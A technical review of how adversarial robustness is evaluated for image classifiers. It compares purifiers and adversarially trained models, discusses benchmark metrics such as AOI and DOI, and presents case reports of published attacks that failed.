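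Energy-based purifiers use a network U that gives low values to natural images and high values to others. They move the input downhill in many small, noisy steps, known as Langevin dynamics:

$$u_{k+1} = u_k - \frac{\eta^2}{2} \nabla U(u_k) + \eta z_k .$$

The version in MEFA takes 1,500 such steps. The original purifier had 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under BPDA with EOT.

Exact gradients don't improve on BPDA here. Differentiating one step gives

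$$\frac{\partial u_{k+1}}{\partial u_k} = I - \frac{\eta^2}{2} \nabla^2 U(u_k),$$

where $\nabla^2 U$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The original network uses leaky ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Every step then has the identity as its Jacobian, and so does the product of all 1,500. The exact gradient is the same as BPDA's crude estimate. Yet the purifier does respond to changes in its input, through the abrupt changes of slope at the borders between linear regions, which the derivative never registers.

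MEFA trained a new energy-based model with the same structure and smooth units. Its accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA, close to the original's score, but only 6.08% (31 of 510 images) under exact gradients. The defence is the same in both results, so the drop of almost 44 points shows the effect of the gradient more cleanly than any comparison across papers.

The 6.08% was measured on the smooth model, and the original has no such measurement. But the two have the same structure and similar scores under BPDA, so the original's 54.9% is weak evidence of robustness. An attacker could also use the smooth model as a better BPDA stand-in for the original.

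### Purifiers from 2026

Three purifiers from this year have higher reported robust accuracy than DiffPure on CIFAR-10. Each was tested with an attack on the whole system, but the quality of the gradients varied. The last column gives accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Purifier | Gradient | Budgets on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PurSAMERE* | BPDA with the identity | ℓ∞ 8/255, ℓ2 1, ℓ1 12 | 69.08% |
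| *TARO*, two noise levels | One-step approximation | ℓ∞ 8/255, ℓ2 0.5 | 88.27% |
| The same | Full | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 71.09% |
| The same, with a model of attacks | Full | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.50% |
| *NADD* | Full | ℓ∞ 8/255, ℓ2 0.5 | 59.52% |

PurSAMERE's figure is the hardest to trust. Its purifier is an optimisation loop with 232 steps, and the attack approximates the gradient by treating the whole loop as the identity. Increasing the attack from 20 to 200 steps lowered accuracy only slightly, to 67.9% on a subset of 1,000 images, but more steps with the same approximate gradient can't show what the accuracy would be under an exact one. PurSAMERE cites projections and the iterative optimisation as reasons for using BPDA, but neither rules out a closer approximation of the gradient through the loop.

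*TARO* explains how such loops can give the attacker the wrong gradient. If the purifier repeatedly moves an image z downhill on a guidance loss G, each step has the Jacobian $I - \eta \nabla^2 G(z)$, the same form as in the energy-based case. By default, PyTorch doesn't track how a gradient computed inside the loop depends on z, so it treats $\nabla G$ as a constant. The second-derivative term then disappears and the attacker gets the identity as the Jacobian, even when using EOT.

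CLIPure is a 2025 purifier that works in the internal representation of an image-and-text model. Its two versions had reported accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. TARO restored the missing gradient terms and measured 0.0% for both.

TARO's own purifier denoises the image at several noise levels at once, using the high levels to suppress the attack and the low ones to restore detail. Its headline results of about 88% come from 20 attack steps with a one-step approximation of the gradient. Those results hinted that the attack was weak, because plain TARO scored 88.27% at 8/255 in ℓ∞ but only 69.21% at 0.5 in ℓ2, while the other defences in the same comparison did better in ℓ2. With full gradients, its ℓ∞ accuracy was 71.09%.

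A second version adds a model of adversarial changes, trained on generated attacks, and kept 87.50% accuracy with full gradients. That is the highest figure here for any purifier under a full-gradient attack, but it comes from 128 images, so the interval is about ±6 points. The attack was AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim found much weaker than PGD against diffusion purifiers. For Score-Opt-O, an earlier optimising purifier, TARO lists 74.22% under full-gradient AutoAttack and 64.96% under PGD, although AutoAttack is supposed to be the stricter test. PGD with full gradients and EOT would be a more convincing test of the 87.50%. The added model may also work less well against attacks unlike those it was trained on, which is the weakness purification was supposed to avoid.

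*NADD* uses a diffusion model with fewer than 38 steps, few enough to compute full gradients. It adds much more noise than DiffPure and then pulls the image back towards a random point at a set distance from the input. It stops pulling before the end of the diffusion process, because otherwise the purifier reconstructs the adversarial perturbation along with the image, and robust accuracy drops to nearly zero.

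Its PGD attack on CIFAR-10 used 512 images and took 200 steps, with 20 random runs per step. This is the most thorough test of the three, and it produced the lowest accuracy. NADD's figure of 59.52% is 3.7 points above that of Lee and Kim's multi-step purifier, but the difference could be due to the choice of images. NADD leaves attacks on its own correction mechanism to future work.

Whether NADD beats adversarial training depends on the attack. In NADD's ℓ∞ comparison, it scored 59.52% under PGD and 71.09% under AutoAttack, while the best adversarially trained network of the same size scored 66.01% and 63.38%. If each defence is judged by its lower score, adversarial training leads by about 4 points in ℓ∞, but NADD leads the best adversarially trained network by 81.03% to 78.80% in ℓ2 at a budget of 0.5.

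On ImageNet, at 4/255, NADD reports a record robust accuracy of 44.23%, with a clean accuracy of 76.23%. The best adversarially trained network it lists has a robust accuracy of 39.11% and a clean accuracy of 63.86%. NADD's ImageNet result comes from AutoAttack, which on CIFAR-10 left its ℓ∞ accuracy 11.6 points higher than PGD did. A similar gap on ImageNet would put NADD below the adversarially trained network at 4/255, though its clean accuracy is 12 points higher. The two curves would then cross between zero and 4/255, but NADD tested no budgets in that range.

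## Benchmarks that rank many defences by their curves

Crossings are easy to miss when each paper tests its own defence at one or two budgets. A benchmark can find them by running many defences through the same sweep. Dong and colleagues did this with eight models on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. These were the ImageNet models:

| Defence | Network | Training budget (ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
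| None | Inception v3 | – | 78.0% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | Inception v3 | 16/255 | 73.5% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | ResNet-50 | 16/255 | 49.0% |
| Feature denoising | ResNet-152 | 16/255 | 64.3% |
| JPEG compression | Inception v3 | – | 77.3% |
| Bit-depth reduction | Inception v3 | – | 61.8% |
| Random resizing and padding | Inception v3 | – | 77.0% |
| RandMix | Inception v3 | – | 52.4% |

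Feature denoising combines PGD adversarial training with extra layers that remove noise from the network's internal features. RandMix randomises the input and comes with a robustness certificate.

On 1,000 validation images, feature denoising had the best curves under all three white-box ℓ∞ attacks (FGSM, BIM and BIM with momentum). JPEG and bit-depth reduction were only slightly more robust than the undefended Inception v3. Dong and colleagues attribute feature denoising's lead to PGD training, but that model was also the only ResNet-152 in the group, so the larger network may explain part of the lead.

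The curve for logit pairing may be too high, because the iterative attacks ran for only 20 steps, which Engstrom and colleagues had found to be too few for that defence.

### Which attacks took account of the defence

Dong and colleagues adapted only the white-box attacks to the defences, using BPDA against transformations such as JPEG compression, and EOT against randomised defences. They generated the transferred attacks on ImageNet from an undefended ResNet-152, without accounting for the transformations.

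Other black-box attacks query the defended system and use its outputs to estimate the direction in which to change the image. Random resizing and RandMix usually had the highest accuracy against these attacks on ImageNet. Dong and colleagues suggest that randomness in the outputs made these estimates unreliable. The high accuracy is weak evidence of robustness because an attacker with more queries could average out the noise.

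Comparing attacks on CIFAR-10 shows which white-box results to trust. The table gives accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. NATTACK uses no gradients and makes up to 20,000 queries per image.

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | BIM | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD training | 87.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% |
| Convex, a certified training method | 66.3% | 36.6% | 34.3% | 33.1% |
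| ADP, an ensemble of three networks | 94.1% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| JPEG compression | 80.9% | 31.2% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Random self-ensemble | 86.1% | 29.0% | 23.5% | 48.6% |

ADP is about as accurate as the PGD-trained model under FGSM, but 36 percentage points less accurate under BIM. NATTACK lowers ADP's accuracy almost 10 points further than BIM does, which suggests gradient masking. Each of the two adversarially trained models' accuracy differs by at most about a point between BIM and NATTACK. The benchmark's main conclusion, that PGD-based adversarial training gave the most robust models, therefore doesn't depend on one attack being unusually weak.

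### Rankings that change with the budget

TRADES beat PGD training at ε = 0.05, or about 13 pixel levels, but did worse at ε = 0.15, or about 38. Dong and colleagues conclude that no single budget can fully describe how two defences compare. This reversal has little practical importance, however, because both models have less than 50% accuracy at 38 levels, and some errors on CIFAR-10 are unavoidable beyond about 34.

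Their results contain another crossing at much smaller budgets. Under BIM, the median distance was 0.018 for the random self-ensemble and 0.016 for Convex, so the self-ensemble was ahead at budgets between those two values. At 8/255 (about 0.031), Convex had the higher accuracy, 34.3% against 23.5%. The order of these two defences would therefore depend on whether they were ranked by median distance or by accuracy at 8/255.

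Risse and colleagues examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 to see how often researchers could have noticed such reversals. Twelve papers reported results at a single budget, and five more used only a handful. Of the five that covered many budgets, three analysed randomised smoothing, which produces a certified radius for each image anyway.

They then attacked small CIFAR-10 networks with PGD. The table converts their error rates to accuracies.

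| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Large margins for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Among the four robust methods, adversarial training ranks first at a budget of ε = 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range that papers commonly use, so a designer could present the same network as the best or the worst of the four by choosing ε. The networks had only two convolutional layers, so the experiment doesn't show that adversarial training falls behind in larger models.

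Liu and colleagues benchmarked 55 ImageNet models on 1,000 images, using AutoAttack with a binary search over budgets, and found that the order of two ResNet-152 models depended on the budget. At 4/255, the model with ordinary PGD training kept 46.7% accuracy and the one with feature denoising kept 41.0%, but at 8/255 the one with feature denoising was ahead. Liu and colleagues had trained the first model at 4/255, whereas the feature-denoising model's designers had trained it at 16/255. A reference budget of 4/255 therefore favours the model trained at that budget.

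They also suggest that two earlier studies got different results because they used different budgets. One found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks, and the other found no advantage.

Some sets of curves do not cross. Liu and colleagues trained several versions of the same Swin Transformer with different techniques against overfitting, and the resulting curves were nearly parallel. The best combination of techniques raised accuracy at 4/255 from 48.7% to 55.6%. One perturbation budget is enough to rank models like these, which share an architecture and a training budget. Training details can obscure comparisons between architectures, however, since they alone changed accuracy by 7 points, while the best transformer beat the best convolutional network by only 2.2 points (62.3% to 60.1%).

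The choice of attack can reverse a ranking even at a fixed budget. Under 100 steps of PGD, a large transformer called XCiT-L kept 57.1% accuracy and a small ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, kept 56.9%. Under AutoAttack, ConvNeXt kept 54.3% and XCiT-L kept 49.6%. PGD's failure on XCiT-L was recognisable because even single-step FGSM lowered the model's accuracy further than PGD did, to 55.7%.

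### The case for a reference budget

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at one reference budget per norm. The budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and the usual ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet is 4/255.

Testing every model at the same fixed ε lets researchers compare a new model with hundreds of old results without rerunning them. It also stops designers from choosing the budget at which their own model looks best. A defence usually comes with a specific claim, such as robustness to changes of up to 8/255. Testing at 8/255 checks that claim directly, whereas poor accuracy at 16/255 doesn't refute it.

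The computation needed for a full curve used to be another strong reason to test at a single budget. Scionis and colleagues report that AutoAttack needed up to 7,566 forward and backward passes per image at one budget on their most robust CIFAR-10 model in ℓ2. Repeating it at ten budgets could take several times as much computation. But their set of minimum-norm attacks produces a whole curve from 12,000 passes, so this reason is now much weaker.

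Designers know the reference budget in advance and can train for it, so the leaderboard may reward a model for placing its decision boundaries just beyond ε. Risse and colleagues suspected this pattern in their MNIST curves. A fixed reference budget is a fair test of a stated claim, but it poorly predicts which model will do better at other budgets.

### Scoring the attacks before the defences

A benchmark of whole curves needs attacks that work well at every budget. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under a common limit on computation. Their software wraps the model and counts every forward and backward pass. It also keeps the best adversarial example an attack finds, since many implementations return only the last one. They found five programming errors. They also found that different implementations of the same attack sometimes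 gave very different results, so naming the attack is not enough to make an evaluation reproducible.

To score an attack, they compare its curve with the attack frontier of all the attacks they tested. The score, which Scionis and colleagues call the Attack Optimality Index (AOI), is

$$\text{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min} - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min} - A_*} .$$

Here $\epsilon_{\min}$ is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy, $A_a$ is the area under the attack's curve up to that budget, and $A_*$ is the area under the frontier. The product $\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min}$ is what $A_a$ would be if the attack never fooled the model on a correctly classified image. An AOI of 0 therefore means that the attack fails completely, and an AOI of 1 means that it matches the frontier.

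Take model A from the theory section, with a clean accuracy of 90%, a largest distance of 16 and an area of 6.3. If an attack returns 9 instead of 5 for one of the ten images, its area is 6.7, and

$$\text{AOI} = \frac{0.9 \times 16 - 6.7}{0.9 \times 16 - 6.3} = \frac{7.7}{8.1} \approx 95\% .$$

Yet at ε = 8 the attack overstates robust accuracy by 10 points, so an attack with a high AOI can still be seriously wrong at one budget. The index also compares an attack only with the others in the pool. If the others all missed the change of size 5, the attack would score 100%.

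### *Adversarial Frontiers*

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues extended this approach from attacks to defences. They tested 30 adversarially trained models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, under the ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 norms, using 1,000 images for each model and norm. The ℓ0 norm counts how many values the attacker changes.

Running every attack in their pool to its limit would take too much computation for routine use, so they chose a smaller set for each norm. Their algorithm starts with no attacks. At each step it either adds an attack or gives more passes to one already chosen, whichever raises average AOI most per extra pass. It stops when it has used all the allowed passes or when no option improves average AOI. They chose the attacks using 17 of the models and checked them on the other 13, where average AOI was almost the same.

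With 12,000 passes per image, these sets had a higher AOI than AutoAttack on most of the 13 held-out models. That comparison favours the sets because the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks. Accuracy at the reference budget is a more neutral test. On average, the new sets lowered ℓ2 accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack, while AutoAttack lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 0.2 points more than the sets. The largest gap was at an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 on an ImageNet model, which kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new set. AutoAttack can therefore overestimate ℓ2 accuracy on ImageNet by several points, but its ℓ∞ results at the reference budgets are hard to improve on.

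To rank the models, Scionis and colleagues define a defence frontier. For each image, they take the largest distance that any model achieved:

$$d_{def}(x) = \max_{f} \, d(x; f) .$$

This describes an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real model for that image. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of a model f is the area under its curve divided by the area under the defence frontier:

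$$\text{DOI}(f) = \frac{A_f}{A_{def}} .$$

Suppose the theory section's two lists of distances cover the images in the same order. The larger of each pair is then 0, 1, 1, 5, 6, 6, 9, 12, 14 and 16, so the frontier has an area of 7.0. Model A has a DOI of 6.3/7.0 = 90%, and model B has 4.7/7.0 = 67%.

### How far the ranks moved

Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by AutoAttack accuracy at ten budgets. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 attacks, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places. On ImageNet with ℓ∞ attacks, all ten models moved by at least two places. The table compares the ℓ2 ranking at the reference budget with the ranking by DOI for six of the CIFAR-10 models.

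| Model | Norm in training | Accuracy at ε = 0.5 | Rank | DOI | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | ℓ2 | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| C5 | ℓ2 | 70.4% | 4 | 63.7% | 5 |
| C19 | ℓ∞ | 70.3% | 5 | 59.5% | 8 |
| C4 | ℓ∞ | 70.1% | 6 | 58.3% | 9 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 58.9% | 15 | 60.4% | 7 |

C8 is 8 points less accurate than C19 at the reference budget but has a much larger area under its curve, so it must be well ahead at other budgets. C9 and C19 also swap order between the two rankings, and Scionis and colleagues show that the curves of these two models cross beyond ε = 0.5. The same model ranks first both by accuracy at the reference budget and by area.

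Some of the changes in rank occur because the models' accuracies are close. At ε = 0.5, 11 of the 20 models have accuracies between 62.2% and 70.4%, so a shift of two or three points can move a model by several places. With 1,000 images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The gap between C8 and C19 is too large to explain this way.

In ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of models whose order reversed beyond the reference budget. I3, an ImageNet model, led I1 by 54.1% to 45.3% at 4/255 but fell behind at larger budgets. Their other ℓ∞ results suggest that rankings at the reference budget can be misleading more often than that. I3 was the most accurate model at 4/255, just ahead of I9 at 54.0%, but its DOI was 75.0%, compared with 83.9% for I9. I9 must therefore have had a substantial lead either at budgets below 4/255 or at larger ones, which would be a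 second reversal.

The choice of norm mattered even more than the budget. C6, which was trained in ℓ∞, ranked first in that norm and in the bottom half in the other three. At the reference budgets, C6 kept 66.7% accuracy in ℓ∞ and 7.8% in ℓ1, whereas C8 kept 35.7% in ℓ∞ and 51.7% in ℓ1. Dong and colleagues reported that the robustness of adversarially trained models carries over from ℓ∞ to ℓ2. These results are compatible with that finding, because a model can be far more robust in ℓ2 than an undefended network and still rank below models trained for ℓ2.

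*Adversarial Frontiers* doesn't settle how purifiers compare. Its attacks all use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can't faithfully evaluate defences with masked gradients or non-differentiable parts. They suggest adding black-box attacks to the pool.

They also propose a way to save computation when comparing a new model with an established one. If the new model's curve after 4,000 passes lies entirely below the old model's after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new model, because more passes can only lower its curve. This is a sensible screening rule, but it doesn't prove that the new model is less robust, since a better attack might lower the old model's curve too.

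### What an area score leaves out

DOI needs no reference budget, but it still requires a choice about how much each budget counts. Since DOI divides every model's area by the same number, it ranks models by area, and so by mean minimum distance. Adding a new defence to the pool can lower the other models' scores but can't change their order.

A mean distance gives every budget from zero up to the largest distance on the plot equal weight. An evaluator who cares more about some budgets can use a weight function w(ε):

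$$\int_0^\infty w(\epsilon)\, \rho(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} W(d_i), \qquad W(d) = \int_0^d w(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon .$$

The RobustBench score puts all the weight at 8/255, while the area under the curve gives every budget a weight of 1. Each weighting is a choice about which attackers matter. With equal weights, an image with a distance of 16 adds as much as sixteen images with a distance of 1, so a few very robust images can offset many fragile ones. The area may also include budgets large enough to destroy the content of some images.

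Cinà and colleagues warn that areas from models with different clean accuracies are not directly comparable. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) proposed an area score that adjusts for the difference. The simplest adjustment is to divide the area by clean accuracy, which gives the mean distance of the correctly classified images. For models A and B, this changes the areas from 6.3 and 4.7 to 7.0 and 6.7, which removes most of A's lead.

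Dividing the area by clean accuracy can reward a worse model. Suppose model A changed so that it misclassified, even without an attack, the two images that had a distance of 1. Its area would fall from 6.3 to 6.1 and its clean accuracy from 90% to 70%, but its adjusted score would rise from 7.0 to 8.7. The score would rise because those two images would no longer count in the average, even though the model did no better on any image.

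Which score to use depends on the question. For a user, an image misclassified without an attack is still a failure, so the unadjusted area is appropriate. To find out whether a training method moves decision boundaries away from the images, it is better to compare distances on the images that both models classify correctly. If the two lists are in the same image order, seven images qualify, and the mean distances are 8.7 for A and 6.7 for B. Neither model can improve this score just by getting fragile images wrong, because both averages then leave them out.

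### Comparing a purifier with an adversarially trained model

None of these benchmarks tests a modern diffusion purifier and an adversarially trained model over the same range of budgets with an attack suited to each. A fair comparison would fix the norm, budgets and test images before any attack runs, and would use the same classifier architecture and size for both defences. The evaluator should also report any extra training data and the purifier's extra computation, because a diffusion model can be much larger than the classifier it protects.

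It also helps to test the undefended classifier and to test the purifier in front of the adversarially trained classifier. If the combination is no more accurate than the adversarially trained classifier alone, the purifier adds little at that budget.

The two defences need different attacks. For the adversarially trained model, AutoAttack or a set of minimum-norm attacks is a good start. For the purifier, the evaluator needs PGD with EOT and full gradients, because attacks with weaker gradients left much higher accuracy in MEFA's re-tests. The evaluator should also test both models with a gradient-free attack. After re-scoring the purifier's attacked images with new random numbers, the evaluator should score each image by its worst result.

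For each defence, the evaluator should keep doubling the number of attack steps, at several budgets, until a doubling lowers accuracy by less than a set amount, such as one percentage point. Giving both attacks the same number of steps would not make the test fair, because one may converge much sooner than the other. The evaluator should check the number of random runs per gradient for the purifier in the same way.

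Using the same images for both models also makes the comparison more precise. For image i, let $D_i$ be 1 if only the adversarially trained model is right, −1 if only the purifier is right, and 0 otherwise. The difference in accuracy is the mean of these values, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s_D}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $s_D$ is their standard deviation. If the evaluator purifies each image several times, $D_i$ can be a fraction and the formula still works.

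Suppose that, out of 512 images, the adversarially trained model alone classifies 90 correctly and the purifier alone classifies 70 correctly. The adversarially trained model leads by 3.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.9 to 8.7 points, so the test doesn't establish which model is more accurate. With the same proportions, the interval would exclude zero at about 800 images. To claim that two curves cross, the evaluator needs a clear lead for one model at one budget and for the other model at another budget.

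The budgets should come from the intended use. An attacker who submits ordinary 8-bit image files can't use ℓ∞ changes smaller than 1/255, and a system whose operators inspect the images may not need to withstand changes they would notice. Clean accuracy matters too if most images are unmodified. If a share q of images is under attack at budget ε, the expected accuracy is

$$(1 - q)\,\rho(0) + q\,\rho(\epsilon).$$

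A purifier with 76% clean accuracy and 33% robust accuracy gives more correct answers overall than an adversarially trained model with 64% and 39%, as long as fewer than two thirds of the images are under attack. If a single successful attack could do serious harm, the defences should be compared by their robust accuracy at the budgets available to the attacker, not by this average.

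## Case reports: published curves that show a failed attack

Readers can often tell from a published table alone that an attack failed. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification*, Fronteau, Paran and Shabou (2023) attacked networks that sort scanned documents into 16 types. One was an EfficientNet, a small convolutional network, preceded by a step that averages the three colour channels. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, it kept 26.2% accuracy under a one-step attack but 76.9% under BIM with 20 steps. The scans were already grey, so averaging the channels did not change clean images, and a ResNet with the same step kept only 0.4% under BIM. When they added momentum to BIM, the EfficientNet's accuracy fell to 16.8%, so the original BIM attack had failed and the network's robust accuracy is no higher than 16.8%.

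### Four checks and the reasons for them

Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks for such failures. The first is that accuracy must not rise with ε, since a true curve never does. A true curve can be level over a range of ε if no image has its minimum adversarial distance in that range, so a flat curve is suspicious but doesn't prove that the attack failed.

Iterative attacks must also beat one-step attacks, since they can take the same first step and then improve on it. If an iterative attack does worse, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after each step for a single image. The loss should move in the attacker's favour at almost every step, and if it doesn't, a smaller step size may help.

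Large budgets must bring accuracy down to guessing or below, by the grey-image argument, and an unlimited budget should bring it to zero. A working attack usually gets accuracy well below guessing at much smaller budgets, because it turns right answers into wrong ones and leaves the wrong ones alone.

Finally, gradient-free attacks should not outperform gradient attacks, because an attacker who has the weights can run both. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image and looking for common features among the images that only the gradient-free attack breaks. Passing this check is less informative than failing it, because randomised defences often stop gradient-free attacks as well, and such attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.

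### Indicators that a program can compute

These checks compare finished results, but *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor et al., 2022) proposes six automated tests of the attack itself, each with a matching fix.

| Indicator | What it detects | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or missing | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies because of randomness in the defence | EOT |
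| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that fails | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving when the attack stopped | More steps or a better step size |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools the network that supplied the gradients but not the defended system | Attack the whole system |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a budget limit | A different loss or starting point |

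Most of these tests need a record of the attack's steps, which papers rarely publish. Readers can diagnose transfer failure without that record if the attack used only the classifier's gradients and a table shows accuracy near zero without the defence and high accuracy with it.

### A flat curve on chest X-rays

In *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024) trained VGG16, VGG19 and a third, combined network to sort children's chest X-rays into normal, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia. Their defence puts an autoencoder, a network that encodes an image and then reconstructs it, in front of the classifier. They attacked 300 test images at each budget, 100 per class, so guessing would score about 33%.

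On clean images, VGG19 scored 84% without the autoencoder. The table gives its accuracy under attack.

| ε | Pixel levels, if pixels run from 0 to 1 | No defence, FGSM | Autoencoder, FGSM | Autoencoder, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.3 | 38% | 42% | 45% |
| 0.006 | 1.5 | 35% | 42% | 43% |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 36% | 43% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 34% | 45% | 46% |
| 0.4 | 102 | 37% | 45% | 47% |

The autoencoder's output runs from 0 to 1, which suggests the same scale for ε, but Ashraf and colleagues don't state which scale they used for the attacks. If it was 0 to 255, even the largest budget would be less than half a pixel level, and rounding the images to whole levels would undo every attack.

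Ashraf and colleagues probably didn't include the autoencoder in the attack. They describe generating folders of attacked images and passing those images through the autoencoder, and they mention no gradient computed through it. They also count only one set of images per attack for all three classifiers, so at least two of the classifiers were probably tested on images computed on a different network.

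With the autoencoder in place, the results fail three of the four checks. VGG19's accuracy under FGSM rises from 42% to 45% as the budget grows from 0.001 to 0.4. If the 300 images were the same at each budget, at least seven that were misclassified at 0.001 were classified correctly at 0.4. PGD also left accuracy higher than FGSM did at all five budgets. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.4 lets an attacker turn every pixel between 0.1 and 0.9 into the same mid-grey, so accuracy should be close to guessing or lower. The measured 45% is about four standard errors above guessing.

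The autoencoder's own damage to the images may explain why the curve is so flat. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, its mean squared error on validation images was 0.0173, a typical error of about 34 levels per pixel. That is more than the attacker could change at any of the first four budgets. VGG19 might score about 45% on reconstructed X-rays even without an attack, but Ashraf and colleagues report no clean accuracy with the autoencoder, so the curve has no point at zero budget.

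The results without the autoencoder have a more basic problem. Accuracy fell from 84% to 38% at the smallest budget and stayed near that level as the budget grew. Across three classifiers, two attacks and five budgets, the 30 undefended accuracies lie between 28% and 38%, with a mean of 33.5%. Guessing would give the same accuracy, and a working attack should push it much lower.

A second table gives recall, the share of each class that the network identifies, averaged with each class weighted by its size. If class c has $n_c$ of the N images and the network gets $t_c$ of them right, this average is

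$$\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N} \cdot \frac{t_c}{n_c} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c t_c ,$$

which is simply the accuracy. The two tables agree for all 30 attacked results. For clean images they don't, as VGG19 has a recall of 0.38 and an accuracy of 84%. VGG16 and the combined network have clean recalls of 0.33 and 0.35, although their accuracies are 86% and 82.6%.

One possible cause is that the program compared the predictions with labels in the wrong order. This would give an expected accuracy of 33% on the attacked images regardless of the attack, and about 35% on the clean test set, whose classes are less balanced. Readers can't confirm this from the publication, and it wouldn't explain the scores of 42–49% with the autoencoder. But the contradiction in the clean results is certain, and it makes the undefended baseline unusable, so the reported gain of up to 16 points from the autoencoder is unreliable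 too.

The headline attack result is also wrong. Ashraf and colleagues report that PGD reduced VGG16's accuracy by up to 67%, but the corresponding table row shows a fall from 86% to 33%, or 53 percentage points. The 67% is the share of images the network misclassified under attack.

The flat curve shows at most that one fixed set of attacked images did little further damage after the autoencoder processed them. Testing the system's robustness would require measuring its clean accuracy and then running PGD through the autoencoder and classifier together. This attack is possible because every layer of the autoencoder has a usable gradient.

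### GraCIAS and the attack that got weaker with more steps

Shukla, Turaga and Anand (2020), in *GraCIAS*, proposed a random transformation that needs no training. It blurs the image with 10 to 60 random 7×7 filters and finds the main directions in which the blurred copies vary. It keeps enough of those directions to cover a randomly chosen 60–95% of the variance, then rebuilds the image from them. On Inception v3, the transformation lowers clean accuracy by 16 points.

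Shukla and colleagues swept FGSM and ten-step PGD across budgets on Inception v3, and their curves show GraCIAS holding up over a wider range than other transformations. Their tables show how far to trust those curves. These are the Inception v3 accuracies at a budget of 16 pixel levels:

| Attack | No defence | JPEG compression | GraCIAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 22.9% | 25.3% | 37.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0.0% | 0.7% | 42.5% |
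| PGD, 100 steps | 0.0% | 0.0% | 44.3% |
| PGD with BPDA, 40 steps | – | 9.8% | 19.7% |

With the GraCIAS defence, accuracy is higher under 40 steps of PGD than under FGSM, and higher still under 100 steps. These three results come from 10,000 images, so a rise of almost 7 points can't be due to chance. The attacks appear to have used only the classifier's gradients, since Shukla and colleagues separately test an attacker who knows the transformation. This is transfer failure in the sense of Pintor and colleagues. PGD is highly effective against the undefended network, but the extra steps probably adapt the perturbation to fine detail that the defence's blur then removes.

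Adding BPDA to 40-step PGD cut accuracy by more than half, so at this budget FGSM overstates robustness by at least 17 points and plain 40-step PGD by at least 22. Shukla and colleagues also plotted a sweep with BPDA. That curve is more informative, but their BPDA attack also has problems. Against JPEG compression, it left 9.8% accuracy, compared with 0.7% for plain PGD with the same number of steps. An attacker who knows about the defence can always ignore that knowledge, so accuracy under BPDA should have been no higher than under plain PGD.

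A test with different filter sizes also suggests that the attack failed. When the budget doubled from 8 to 16 pixel levels, accuracy under BPDA rose from 17.4% to 18.9% with 5×5 filters and fell only from 22.4% to 19.7% with the standard 7×7 filters.

The BPDA attack treated the whole transformation as the identity, and a little algebra gives a better gradient. The rebuilt image is a weighted sum of the blurred copies. If $h_i$ are the random filters, $a_i$ the weights and ∗ is convolution, then

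$$P(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i \, (x * h_i) = x * \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i h_i \Big).$$

The output is therefore the input blurred by a single 7×7 filter that depends on the image and the random draws. An attacker can hold the weights fixed, differentiate through that blur exactly and average over many draws. This would steer the attack towards changes that survive the blur.

Shukla and colleagues tried EOT with 100 runs, which left 40.2% accuracy, and EOT with BPDA, which left 19.1%. They conclude that averaging fails to capture the transformation's randomness. The poor result could equally come from a bad gradient, which averaging doesn't repair. To separate the two explanations, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random numbers and attacking again. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't the cause.

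*GraCIAS* also gives a proof that the directions found for a clean image and its attacked version are close when the perturbation is small. This doesn't stop an attack from changing the predicted label, because that takes only a small change in the classifier's input.

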